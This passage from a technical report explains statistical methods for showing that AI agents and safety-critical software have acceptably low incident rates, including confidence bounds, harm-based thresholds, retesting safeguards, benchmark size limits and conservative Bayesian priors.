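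An error of 0.1 percentage points is small enough for a limit of a few percent. But Levy and Perl illustrate their procedure with an automatic braking system whose limit is 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, which is a million times smaller than that error. The language-model scores also often failed the test for a bell curve. Levy and Perl accept that the method gives no formal guarantee in such cases, which seriously restricts its use on AI agents.

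The braking example shows how a regulator could divide one limit among several causes of failure, though it also has no measured data. Levy and Perl consider glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, and weight each by how often it occurs. Suppose glare affects 1% of driving hours, scratches affect 0.1%, and noise is always present. If each cause gets a third of the total, the limits are 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour of glare, 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour with a scratched lens, and 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour for noise. The developer would still have to convert these into limits per image, because gRoMA estimates the chance of an error on one altered image.

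### Hoeffding's inequality and the exact bound

Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average of n independent measurements that all lie between 0 and 1. The probability that this average falls short of the true mean by t or more is at most

e^(−2nt²)

Setting this to 5% and solving for t gives the margin to add to the observed average:

t = √(ln 20 / 2n)

For 10,000 runs, the margin is √(2.996/20,000) = 0.0122, so if none of the runs contained an incident, the upper bound is 1.22%. The exact bound for the same result is 0.03%, about 40 times lower.

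| Clean runs | 95% bound from Hoeffding's inequality | Exact 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.2% | 2.95% |
| 10,000 | 1.22% | 0.030% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.12% | 0.00030% |

Hoeffding's margin is so wide because it allows for the most variable data possible, such as a coin that lands heads half the time. Rare incidents vary much less from one sample to the next, and the exact bound is tighter because it accounts for this. Hoeffding's bound also falls more slowly as clean runs accumulate. Lowering it tenfold takes a hundred times as many clean runs, compared with ten times as many for the exact bound.

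For the braking system, Levy and Perl suggest using Hoeffding's inequality to calculate in advance how large a sample would certify 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence. This method requires a sample of about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, even if the average failure score is zero. The exact method would need 4.6 billion trials without a failure, about 500 million times fewer. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's bounds are "notoriously conservative" and could force developers to abandon systems that are safe enough.

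gRoMA has a reason to use Hoeffding's inequality, because it averages scores that can take any value between 0 and 1, while the exact bound needs a count of failures. A developer who counts incidents has no such reason. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing systems trained by reinforcement learning, counts failed episodes and uses the exact Clopper–Pearson bound.

### Deriving a threshold from tolerable harm

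A regulator can start from the number of incidents that society would tolerate in a year, H, and divide it by the expected number of sessions, N:

T = H/N

Suppose people use an agent for a billion sessions a year. If one unauthorised access in 100 causes serious damage, and society would tolerate one case of serious damage a year, then it would tolerate 100 unauthorised accesses a year. The threshold is therefore 100/10⁹ = 10⁻⁷ per session. For a much worse incident, society might tolerate only one every ten years. The threshold would then be 0.1/10⁹ = 10⁻¹⁰ per session, which would take far more evidence to meet.

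A fixed limit per session allows more harm as use grows. At a limit of 10⁻⁷, a billion sessions a year would produce up to 100 incidents on average, and ten billion would produce up to 1,000. To keep the total at 100, the regulator would have to lower the limit to 10⁻⁸, and an agent that passed in its first year might need more evidence to stay on the market. Alternatively, the regulator could approve the agent for a maximum number of sessions and require a new application before it exceeds that number. If several companies sell similar agents, the regulator must also divide the tolerable total among them, or each new competitor will add to it.

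Limits should also depend on severity, because a single rate for all incidents can hide a few terrible ones among many trivial ones. Koessler and colleagues give an example from Dutch nuclear regulation, where the maximum yearly probability of an accident falls with the square of the number of deaths, so an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times less likely. Under the same rule, a regulator that tolerates 100 incidents a year of one kind would tolerate one a year of a kind ten times as harmful, and one a century of a kind a hundred times as harmful. For a billion sessions a year, the three thresholds are 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹¹ incidents per session. If the regulator cared only about total expected harm, the second and third would be 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁹.

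*Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a paper on validating AI agents, recommends zero tolerance for the most serious events. It treats a limit on the overall rate of unsafe actions mainly as a signal for closer review, and advises against using it as the only reason to block a system. But an agent that has done only ten runs will probably have no serious events, so it would pass a zero-tolerance test. A regulator could avoid this by requiring both that none of the most serious events have occurred and that the upper bound is below the limit.

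Separate limits on each kind of incident can add up to a higher total than anyone intended. An agent with ten kinds of incident, each just under 10⁻⁷ per session, could have a total rate close to 10⁻⁶. US regulators of rocket launches used to set separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. According to Koessler and colleagues, the regulators replaced these with one combined limit of 100 in a million, which left the total roughly unchanged. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that AI developers' safety frameworks mostly treat risks one at a time and often give no method, or only a vague one, for combining them.

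Deciding how much harm to tolerate is a political judgement, and regulators disagree widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from once in a million years to once in 100 billion years, depending on the industry and country. Like Levy and Perl, they think public authorities should ideally make this choice, because the companies do not bear all of the harm.

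### Whether the threshold should settle the decision

Koessler and colleagues argued for risk thresholds two years before Levy and Perl, but did not want the thresholds to settle decisions automatically. Their thresholds limit the likelihood and severity of harm to society, such as deaths from a cyberattack. AI companies already use capability thresholds, which instead identify skills that would make a model too dangerous without further safeguards. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies continue to rely mainly on these for now and use risk thresholds to help set them. A company would trace how a capability could lead to harm, then estimate the capability level at which the risk would become unacceptable.

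Koessler and colleagues' main reservation is that nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably. Researchers have few past incidents to learn from and do not understand well why AI systems fail. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. A threshold can make the estimates even less reliable by rewarding companies for low ones. To counter this, they suggest that regulators check the estimates or that outside experts each assess one step of a possible attack.

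An upper confidence bound on counted incidents answers part of this objection. It allows for the small number of observations and leaves less room for opinion in the final calculation. It helps much less with harms such as a biological attack, which depend on what people do with a model's output after the session ends. Developers would also have an incentive to define incidents narrowly or choose easy tasks. Koessler and colleagues note that potentially harmful events are usually easier to estimate than harm itself, but that deciding how many to accept is harder. Unauthorised access may do no damage, so a regulator needs to estimate how often it leads to something worse.

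They also suggest milder consequences for exceeding a threshold than automatic refusal. The company could have to carry out more detailed evaluations, or notify its board or a regulator, who might have the power to veto the release. A regulator could also use two limits, as the UK does for the risk that a nuclear plant poses to members of the public. The UK treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 a year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. In between, the operator must reduce the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

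Levy and Perl leave less room for judgement, since a system is certified if and only if its bound meets the limit. Koessler and colleagues would give risk thresholds a larger role if estimates improved, so the two positions could move closer for incidents that developers can count. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls for both risk thresholds and a safety margin. An upper bound allows for sampling error, but the developer would need a further margin for incidents that nobody noticed.

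### Choosing the confidence level

A regulator has to choose both a threshold and a confidence level. The threshold expresses how much risk people will tolerate in deployment. *CORE-RL* explains that the confidence level controls only the uncertainty from a limited sample.

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% cuts the chance of passing a system whose incident rate is just above the threshold from one in 20 to one in 100, and requires only about 1.5 times as many runs without an incident. A regulator worried about lucky results therefore has good reason to ask for 99%.

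The harm each mistake would do should also affect the choice. Kaur uses decision theory to set the standard of evidence. If approving an unacceptable system would do 99 times as much damage as delaying an acceptable one, the regulator should approve a system only when the probability that it is unacceptable is below 1%. A 99% confidence level does not guarantee this, since it is not the probability that a particular system is acceptable.

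Kaur's approach deals with this by measuring how far a result shifts the odds. If the regulator starts with even odds between a rate of one in a million and a rate of practically zero, it needs a result that shifts them by a factor of 99. About 4.6 million clean runs would do this, close to the number needed for 99% confidence. If the alternative to one in a million is half that rate, the regulator needs twice as many runs, because the two rates are harder to tell apart.

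### Retesting until the system passes

A developer whose agent fails can simply test it again. Suppose the agent's true rate is exactly one in a million, so it has a 5% chance of completing 3 million runs without an incident. If the developer makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

or 40%. The developer could then submit the successful attempt and say nothing about the others. Nothing in that record would look unusual, and the formula would still give an upper bound of one in a million.

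Pre-registration makes failed tests harder to hide. Before a test starts, the developer files a plan that specifies the version of the agent, the definition of an incident, the number of runs and the threshold, so there is a record of the test even if the agent fails it. Kaur points out that medicine adopted pre-registered trials, large enough to detect the effects in question, after failures such as thalidomide, which had seemed safe in small studies.

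*READY or Not* (2026) takes a similar approach to AI agents in businesses. In a clinical example, the developer uses one set of cases to pick a cut-off score above which the agent's answers are accepted without review. The developer then freezes the cut-off, tests the agent on 375 other cases, and calculates an exact 95% lower bound on the success rate of the accepted answers. Freezing the cut-off stops the developer from adjusting it to suit the test, although someone must still make sure that the developer reports every test.

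If the agent has not changed between attempts, the regulator can pool their results. At a rate of one incident per million runs, ten attempts of 3 million runs each would produce 30 incidents on average. With 30 incidents, the upper bound is 40.69 in 30 million, or about 1.4 per million, so the agent fails even if some attempts had no incidents.

Pooling makes less sense if the developer has modified the agent after each failure, because the older runs came from a different system. The regulator can instead divide the 5% chance of error among the attempts, allowing 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second, and halving the allowance for each later attempt. The total never exceeds 5% for any number of attempts. For a threshold of one in a million, the first attempt requires 3.7 million clean runs, the second 4.4 million and the third 5.1 million.

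Statisticians have also developed upper bounds that remain valid whenever the developer stops testing. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses one to decide when testing has found enough of an agent's failure modes. The bound applies to the probability that the next session will reveal a kind of failure not seen before. It excludes repeats of known failures, which the paper assumes a developer can often fix or plan for.

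The method is based on imaginary bets, and a simple version also works for ordinary incident rates. A tester starts with one unit of money and, on each run, bets half of the current total that the agent's incident rate is below the threshold T. Each clean run multiplies the total by 1 + T/2, and each incident roughly halves it. If the true rate is T or higher, the bets cannot make money on average, and the total has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The developer can therefore check the total after every run and stop testing as soon as it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of passing an unacceptable agent.

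This freedom to stop at any time requires more runs than a fixed-length test. For a threshold of one in a million, the tester reaches 20 units after about 6 million clean runs, and each incident adds another 1.4 million. Li and colleagues spread the money over many bet sizes instead of always betting half. In the simple version, this lowers the requirement to about 4.5 million runs with no incidents or 6.9 million with one. A fixed-length test needs 3 million runs if it allows no incidents or 4.74 million if it allows one, but the developer must choose which test to use before starting.

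Li and colleagues tried their full method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents. An AI judge had identified the failures, and a program had sorted them into 538 types. They ran 1,000 simulated tests, drawing sessions at random. Over the course of 3,000 sessions, the probability of seeing a new type of failure fell from about 15% to below 10%. The upper bound stayed above the true probability throughout in 97.3% of the tests, more than the guaranteed 95%. These probabilities are far higher than one in a million. The method also treats a trivial new failure the same as a disastrous one. The guarantee requires the developer to include every session, because discarding a bad record and starting again counts as another attempt.

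## The case that testing cannot show the rates that matter

Accepting a system only if the upper bound on its incident rate is below the threshold assumes that a developer can collect enough evidence to pass. In the early 1990s, software engineers writing mainly about aircraft and reactor software argued that nobody can do this for the most dangerous systems, because it would take thousands of years of running without a failure. Other researchers have since made the same argument about driverless cars and AI models.

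### Software that would take thousands of years to test

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss computers with extremely low permitted failure rates, such as 10⁻⁹ per hour for airliners and 10⁻¹² per hour for a processor on urban trains. They consider the aviation figure reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

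They then ask how much a clean record reveals. Suppose that a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and that an observer began by treating every failure rate λ as equally plausible. A clean record has probability e^(−λt₀) at each rate, so Bayes' rule gives high rates less weight as t₀ grows. Averaging over all rates with these weights gives the probability that the program runs for another t hours without failing:

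t₀ / (t₀ + t)

This probability is one half when t equals t₀. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, but only about one chance in 1,000 of running another million. For an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it would first have to run for a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini accept that this observer is unrealistically ignorant, since engineers usually know something about how a program was built. But a short test adds little to that knowledge. In one of their examples, a program must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, and it is tested for 1,000 hours. An observer who believes the program meets this requirement after it passes the test must have believed beforehand that it had a 46% chance of running that long. The test raised the figure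 by only four percentage points.

Engineers can learn about a mechanical part faster by putting it under more stress than it will meet in use. Software has no equivalent, because it usually fails on particular combinations of events rather than under excessive load. Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns, since the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system in which total test time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Each repair may also introduce a new fault, which only more testing can rule out.

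Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, made a similar argument the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If engineers tested 10,000 copies at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average. Showing with 95% confidence that the system is at least that reliable would take about three times as long, even if no copy failed. They add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such a system.

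They also doubt that redundancy solves the problem. A manufacturer could ask three teams to write the same program separately, then use whichever output at least two versions agree on. If each version failed once in 10,000 hours, and the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about three times in 100 million hours. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed together much more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder than others, so different programmers get the same ones wrong. If joint failures happened once in ten million hours, testers would need more than 1,000 years to have a reasonable chance of seeing one.

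Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on software to this degree. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which an operator could never assume a probability of failure on demand below 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software and had to get any further reduction in risk from separate safety systems. Testing can still support a claim of 10⁻⁴. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

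### Driverless cars

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, apply the formula for a clean record to driverless cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a rate no higher than this, a developer would need

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

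without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would probably fail the test, because they would cause three deaths on average over that distance. After one death, the developer would need about 435 million miles. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

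Injury rates are much easier to test. Human drivers were involved in 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that self-driving cars do no worse. Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles by 2015, with 11 crashes and no deaths. That record gives an upper bound of 230 deaths per 100 million miles, about 210 times the human rate, mainly because the cars had driven so few miles.

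A larger fleet can collect the evidence faster. In December 2025, Derek Jones, a software engineering researcher, called the 400-year figure "silly" on a mailing list for safety specialists. He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The same fleet would cover 275 million miles in about five months.

Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass operation at all. A developer can put 100,000 cars on the road only after someone has answered that question. Strigini compared this to certifying a new airliner. Regulators know that most large airliners have had low accident rates, but they must decide in advance whether a new type will be an exception. A fleet's later record can confirm that approval was right, but if it was wrong, passengers and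 other road users will have borne the risk.

### Kaur's evidential ceiling

Kaur, who works at the security firm APIsec, makes this argument about AI models. The paper is a preprint from July 2026, but its main results follow from a few lines of algebra that readers can check.

Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between unacceptable and acceptable risk, given a fixed number of trials. A developer seeking approval can get no better result than a clean record, so the ceiling depends on how strongly a clean record favours the lower risk. Let p₁ be an unacceptable harm rate and p₀ an acceptable one. A clean record of n independent trials has probability (1 − p₁)ⁿ at the first rate and (1 − p₀)ⁿ at the second. The likelihood ratio is one divided by the other:

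Λ = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

Multiplying the earlier odds by Λ gives the new odds. If Λ is close to 1, the test has hardly changed them.

A model with a harm rate of 0.001 has a 59.4% chance of giving no harmful responses to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, compared with 77.1% for a model with a rate of 0.0005. The ratio of these probabilities is 0.77, so someone who began with even odds on the two rates would still see a 44% chance of the higher rate after a test with no harmful responses. Rescoring or combining the same results cannot lower the ratio. A stricter definition of harm could help, but it would change what the test counts.

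The same 520 prompts are much more informative about common harms. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean record shifts the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of about 14. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. The earlier figure of 298 prompts for a 1% harm rate, from Kaur's first version, leaves the chance of false certification just above 5%. The corrected figure is 299.

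When harmful outputs are very rare, observing one is much stronger evidence about their rate than a clean test run. Suppose the true rate is either one in 100,000 or one in 200,000. A clean run of 520 prompts changes the odds by only about 0.3%, while a single harmful output almost doubles the odds in favour of the higher rate. A small test can therefore give warning of a rare harm, but a clean result provides almost no reassurance.

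Kaur also calculates where reassurance runs out. For a clean record to shift the odds by at least a factor of two between a rate p and half that rate, p must be above roughly

p = 2 ln 2 / N

where N is the largest number of trials that a developer can run. Kaur assumes a maximum of 100,000, which puts the boundary at about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 72,000. For harms rarer than this, Kaur advises developers to stop building larger benchmarks and use other kinds of evidence. The preprint does not claim that any particular harm, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, because nobody has reliable figures.

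### The audit of eight test suites

Kaur applies these formulas to eight widely used test suites. The smallest, XSTest, has 250 prompts, and the largest, a Chinese-language part of SafetyBench, has 2,100. Seven of the eight are big enough to keep false certification below 5% at a harm rate of 1%. None is big enough to do so at a rate of 0.1%, which would take 2,995 prompts.

For each harm rate, the table gives the probability that a model with that rate would produce a clean record. The last row extends Kaur's calculation to a rate of one in a million.

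| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | Below 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | Below 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.98% | 99.95% | 99.8% | 90.5% |

Comparing two models' harm rates takes more prompts than putting an upper bound on one model's rate. If one model has a harm rate of 1% and another has a rate of 0.5%, a test with AdvBench would detect the difference only 22.6% of the time, and a test with the largest suite only 59.3% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

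The audit covers the size of the suites, and Kaur assumes the harm rates instead of measuring them. The suites also measure different things. For example, XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The table therefore describes what a given number of independent trials can show, regardless of the prompts' quality.

### Cheap and parallel runs

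One reply is that an AI agent is much easier to test than an aircraft, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once and a failed simulation hurts nobody. Kaur's maximum of 100,000 trials is also an assumption about budgets. With 30 million trials, the boundary given by the same formula moves from one in 72,000 to about one in 22 million.

Butler and Finelli also identified systems that developers could test quickly enough. They assumed that each test takes a tenth of a second. Testing to their standard would then take over a million years for a flight-control program that receives ten inputs a second, but only 1.3 years for one that receives one input a day. A program with fewer inputs has fewer chances to fail, so it can meet the same hourly limit with a higher failure rate per input. But they warned that someone must also check whether each answer is correct, which often takes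 longer than running the program.

The time and money needed to test an AI agent depend on the task. Suppose that each run takes ten minutes and costs $1 in computing, that the developer can run 10,000 copies at once, and that a reviewer spends five minutes on each log and works 1,800 hours a year. The table shows how much time and money a clean record at 95% confidence would then require.

| Threshold per run | Clean runs needed | Running time | Computing cost | Human review |
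|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 minutes | $30,000 | 1.4 person-years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 5 hours | $300,000 | 14 person-years |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 2 days | $3 million | 140 person-years |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3 weeks | $30 million | 1,400 person-years |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 7 months | $300 million | 14,000 person-years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 6 years | $3 billion | 140,000 person-years |

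On these assumptions, a large AI company could test for a threshold of one in a million, and perhaps one in ten million. The company would probably replace the agent before a test for one in 100 million ended. More computers would shorten the test without reducing its cost. An agent that works for hours on each task would cost far more per run, which could make even a test for one in a million unaffordable.

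As the target incident rate falls, human review of the logs becomes impractical before the computing needed to run the tests does. To show a rate much below one in 100,000, the developer would have to use software to check most of the logs, and the bound would then depend on how many incidents that software misses.

The number of runs in the table is also a minimum, because it assumes that the runs are independent. Developers often produce test tasks by varying a few templates, and an agent that handles one version safely will probably handle similar ones safely. Kaur gives a standard rough correction for this. If tasks come in groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 3 million runs provide about as much information as 880,000 independent ones.

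Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) argue in *CUBICS* that one overall failure rate rarely suits machine-learning components, because their performance depends heavily on the situation. A camera system, for instance, is more likely to fail in heavy rain. They divide operating conditions by features such as rain, wind and time of day, which gives eight situations if each feature has two values. A regulator who wanted an agent to meet the same threshold in each of eight situations would need eight times as many clean runs. Herd and colleagues also note that industry seldom has complete statistical evidence for a whole system, so safety cases combine figures for some components with qualitative arguments for the rest.

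Cheap runs also do less to help a widely used agent, because wide use calls for a lower threshold. With a threshold of H/N, the tolerable incidents per year divided by the year's sessions, a clean record must contain about

3 / (H/N) = (3/H) × N

runs. The test must therefore be 3/H times as large as a whole year's use. If society would tolerate 100 incidents a year, the developer needs clean runs equal to 3% of a year's sessions, which is 30 million for an agent with a billion sessions. If it would tolerate one incident a year, the test must be three times as large as a year's use, and for one incident a decade it must be thirty times as large.

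This ratio does not depend on the cost of a run. A cheaper agent is cheaper to test, but people will probably use it more, and more use requires a larger test. Repeated runs can therefore support a threshold for incidents that society would accept dozens of times a year. For a disaster that should happen less than once a decade, the developer would have to simulate more than thirty years of the agent's entire use without a failure.

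The developer could also count real sessions towards the total, but most of them would come after release, when an incident could harm people outside the test.

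## The case for combining test results with prior evidence

A developer that cannot do three million test runs may still have other evidence about an agent's safety. Its engineers may have restricted which computers the agent can reach, checked the code that enforces the restriction, and monitored an earlier version in use for a year. This evidence does not affect the upper confidence bound, which depends only on the test results. Some reliability researchers argue that a claim about an incident rate should draw on both kinds of evidence, and they use Bayesian statistics to combine them.

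### Adding earlier evidence to a count

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses how plausible each incident rate was before the test. The analyst updates the prior with the test results and gets a new distribution, the posterior.

For incident rates, analysts often choose a gamma distribution as the prior because it keeps the calculation simple. It has two parameters, a and b, which act roughly like a incidents in b earlier runs. If the test then produces c incidents in n runs, the posterior is another gamma distribution with parameters

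a + c and b + n,

and its mean is (a + c)/(b + n). Statisticians call this the gamma-Poisson update.

An analyst with no earlier evidence still has to choose a and b. One standard choice is the Jeffreys prior, which has a = ½ and b = 0. Its advantage is that analysts reach the same conclusion whether they describe an agent by its incident rate or by the average number of runs between incidents. After n clean runs, the 95th percentile of the posterior is

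1.92/n,

compared with 3.00/n for the confidence bound. An agent would therefore need 1.92 million clean runs to meet a threshold of one in a million, instead of 3 million.

The Jeffreys limit requires fewer incident-free runs than the confidence bound because its prior gives extra weight to very low rates. A flat prior, with a = 1 and b = 0, gives an upper limit of 3.00/n, the same as the confidence bound. But an agent with a true rate of one in a million has a 15% chance of completing 1.92 million runs without an incident, so a regulator who used the Jeffreys limit would raise the chance of passing an agent just above the threshold from 5% to 15%.

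Herd and colleagues also treat a prior as imaginary data. For a component that either works or fails, their method usually adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After 10,000 runs without a failure, the expected failure probability is then 1 in 10,002. An analyst can give the prior more weight by adding more imaginary observations, but then needs more real ones to reduce the uncertainty.

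### Borrowing runs from an earlier model

A prior can also contain real data from an earlier version of the system. Suppose that the previous agent completed 5 million runs without an incident and the new one has completed 500,000. The developer could count each old run as a fraction w of a new one. Starting from the Jeffreys prior, the 95% limit is

1.92 / (500,000 + w × 5,000,000).

| Value of an old run, compared with a new one | Effective number of clean runs | 95% limit per million runs |
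|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500,000 | 3.8 |
| 10% | 1 million | 1.9 |
| 30% | 2 million | 0.96 |
| 50% | 3 million | 0.64 |
| 100% | 5.5 million | 0.35 |

The new agent meets a threshold of one in a million if each old run counts as at least 28% of a new one. Incidents in the old record get the same weight as the old runs. If the previous agent had had two incidents, the limit at a weight of 50% would be 1.3 per million, and the new agent would not meet the threshold.

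The test results cannot determine w, because even if the update had raised the incident rate to one in a million runs, the new agent would still have a 61% chance of completing 500,000 runs without an incident. Engineers have to judge how similar the two versions are, and a developer who wants approval has a reason to judge them very similar.

Even if engineers were certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, reusing the old probabilities could lead them to underestimate its failure rate. Suppose they think the old version failed either once in 100 runs or once in 100,000, with equal probability. The update reduces the higher rate to one in 10,000 and leaves the lower rate unchanged. The new version then completes 1,000 runs without a failure. An engineer who reuses the old probabilities will conclude that it fails about once in 100,000 runs, because a rate of one in 100 would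 almost certainly have produced a failure. But a rate of one in 10,000 usually would not, so the correct estimate is about five failures in 100,000 runs.

### The worst prior that fits a few beliefs

Experts can seldom justify a complete prior. They may be willing to say they are 90% sure of a particular claim, but not to give a probability for every possible failure rate. Assessors had this difficulty in the early 1990s with the reactor protection software at Sizewell B. The software was originally supposed to have a probability of failure on demand of at most 10⁻⁴, and experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that 10⁻³ would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could also shut the reactor down. Regulators accepted the lower standard because of how the company had produced the software and how thoroughly engineers had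 analysed it. Later tests supported the 10⁻³ figure.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recount this history in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. They report that some of those involved seemed to argue that, because they were reasonably confident in 10⁻⁴, they could safely treat 10⁻³ as true. Bishop and colleagues investigate when that reasoning holds.

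Expert belief alone supports only a weak bound on a system's chance of failure. Suppose an expert is 99% confident that a system fails at most once in 2,000 demands, but says nothing about the other 1%. In the worst case, there is a 1% chance that the system always fails, so the chance of failure on the next demand is just over 1%. A few tests lower this figure quickly, because a system that fails often will soon fail a test. After 50 demands without a failure, the worst-case chance is about 1 in 1,750.

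No amount of testing can bring this figure below 1 in 2,000, because the expert has stated no belief about lower rates. The figure can go lower if the expert also states a probability that the system has no relevant faults and so cannot fail.

This approach is conservative Bayesian inference. The analyst considers every prior that agrees with the expert's few stated beliefs and uses the one that gives the worst result. Suppose an expert is 90% confident that failure is impossible, says nothing about the other 10%, and then sees 10,000 clean demands. Bishop and colleagues prove that the worst prior in such a case puts the whole 10% on a single failure probability, z. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

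0.1 × z × (1 − z)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ / [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − z)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰].

If z is one in 1,000, the clean record practically rules it out, and the formula gives 5 × 10⁻⁹. If z is one in a million, the record is very weak evidence against it, but such a system rarely fails, so the formula gives 10⁻⁷. The worst value of z is about one in 9,600, which gives 3.9 × 10⁻⁶, or about four in a million. A system with that failure rate would have had a fair chance of passing the tests and would still fail often enough to matter.

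An older result by Bishop and Bloomfield gives nearly the same answer. They show that a program with N initial faults has an expected failure rate of at most N/(et) after t units of use, where e is about 2.718. With an average of 0.1 initial faults and 10,000 demands, the limit is 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ per demand.

Lowering the 90% changes the result considerably.

| Prior confidence that failure is impossible | Worst-case chance of failure on the next demand, after 10,000 clean demands | Clean demands needed to bring that chance down to one in a million |
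|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 3,700 |
| 90% | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 39,000 |
| 50% | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 280,000 |
| 10% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 million |
| 1% | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.6 million |

An expert who is sure that the system can fail, and says nothing else about it, gets no useful limit however long the record.

The figures in the table are average chances of failure, so they are not comparable with a 95% limit such as 1.92/n. The Jeffreys prior gives an average of 0.5/n, or 5 × 10⁻⁵ after 10,000 demands without a failure. That is higher than the worst case for an expert who starts at 50% and lower than the worst case for one who starts at 10%.

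Filling the gap in the expert's beliefs with a prior that treats all failure probabilities as equally likely can be badly optimistic, as Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) show in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*. Suppose an expert is 50% confident that a system cannot fail, and it completes 1,000 demands without failure. If every failure probability was equally likely for a faulty system, the chance of another 1,000 clean demands is 99.95%. Under the worst prior consistent with the expert's 50% confidence, it is only 83%. The flat prior assumes that a faulty system fails on half of its demands on average, so even a short clean record appears to prove that the system has no faults.

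Later papers have extended the method. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) applies it to cases where test results may not be independent, because ignoring even slight correlation between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that the worst-case answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian one as the expert specifies more of the prior.

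### Releasing a system in stages

Companies often begin with a few copies of a new system and add more if nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculate how quickly a company could do this with driverless vehicles. They work out how much further a fleet can drive before the chance of any accident exceeds a chosen level, such as 5%, and call this distance the confidence horizon. They use it instead of trying to show that the accident rate is below a permanent limit.

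Let P be the prior confidence that the vehicles' driving system cannot cause an accident, and suppose that the fleet will now drive k times as far as it already has. If the system is faulty, let s be the chance that it would have got through the past driving without an accident. The chance of no accident in the next stretch is

[P + (1 − P) × sᵏ⁺¹] / [P + (1 − P) × s].

Nobody knows s, so the analyst uses the value that gives the lowest chance of no accident. With P = 90% and k = 3, that value is 0.62 and the chance of no accident is 95%. Each accident-free stretch therefore justifies a further stretch three times as long.

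The prior confidence the company needs depends on how much further it wants to drive. For a 95% chance of no accident, it needs a prior confidence of 50% to drive a fifth of the distance it has already driven, 82% to drive the same distance again, and 95% to drive 100 times as far. In the last case the past record adds almost nothing, because the prior confidence must already be about as high as the 95% target.

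A growing fleet reaches the horizon sooner. If a factory adds cars at a steady rate, the total distance driven grows with the square of time. After one year without an accident, a horizon of three times the distance already driven will last only one more year.

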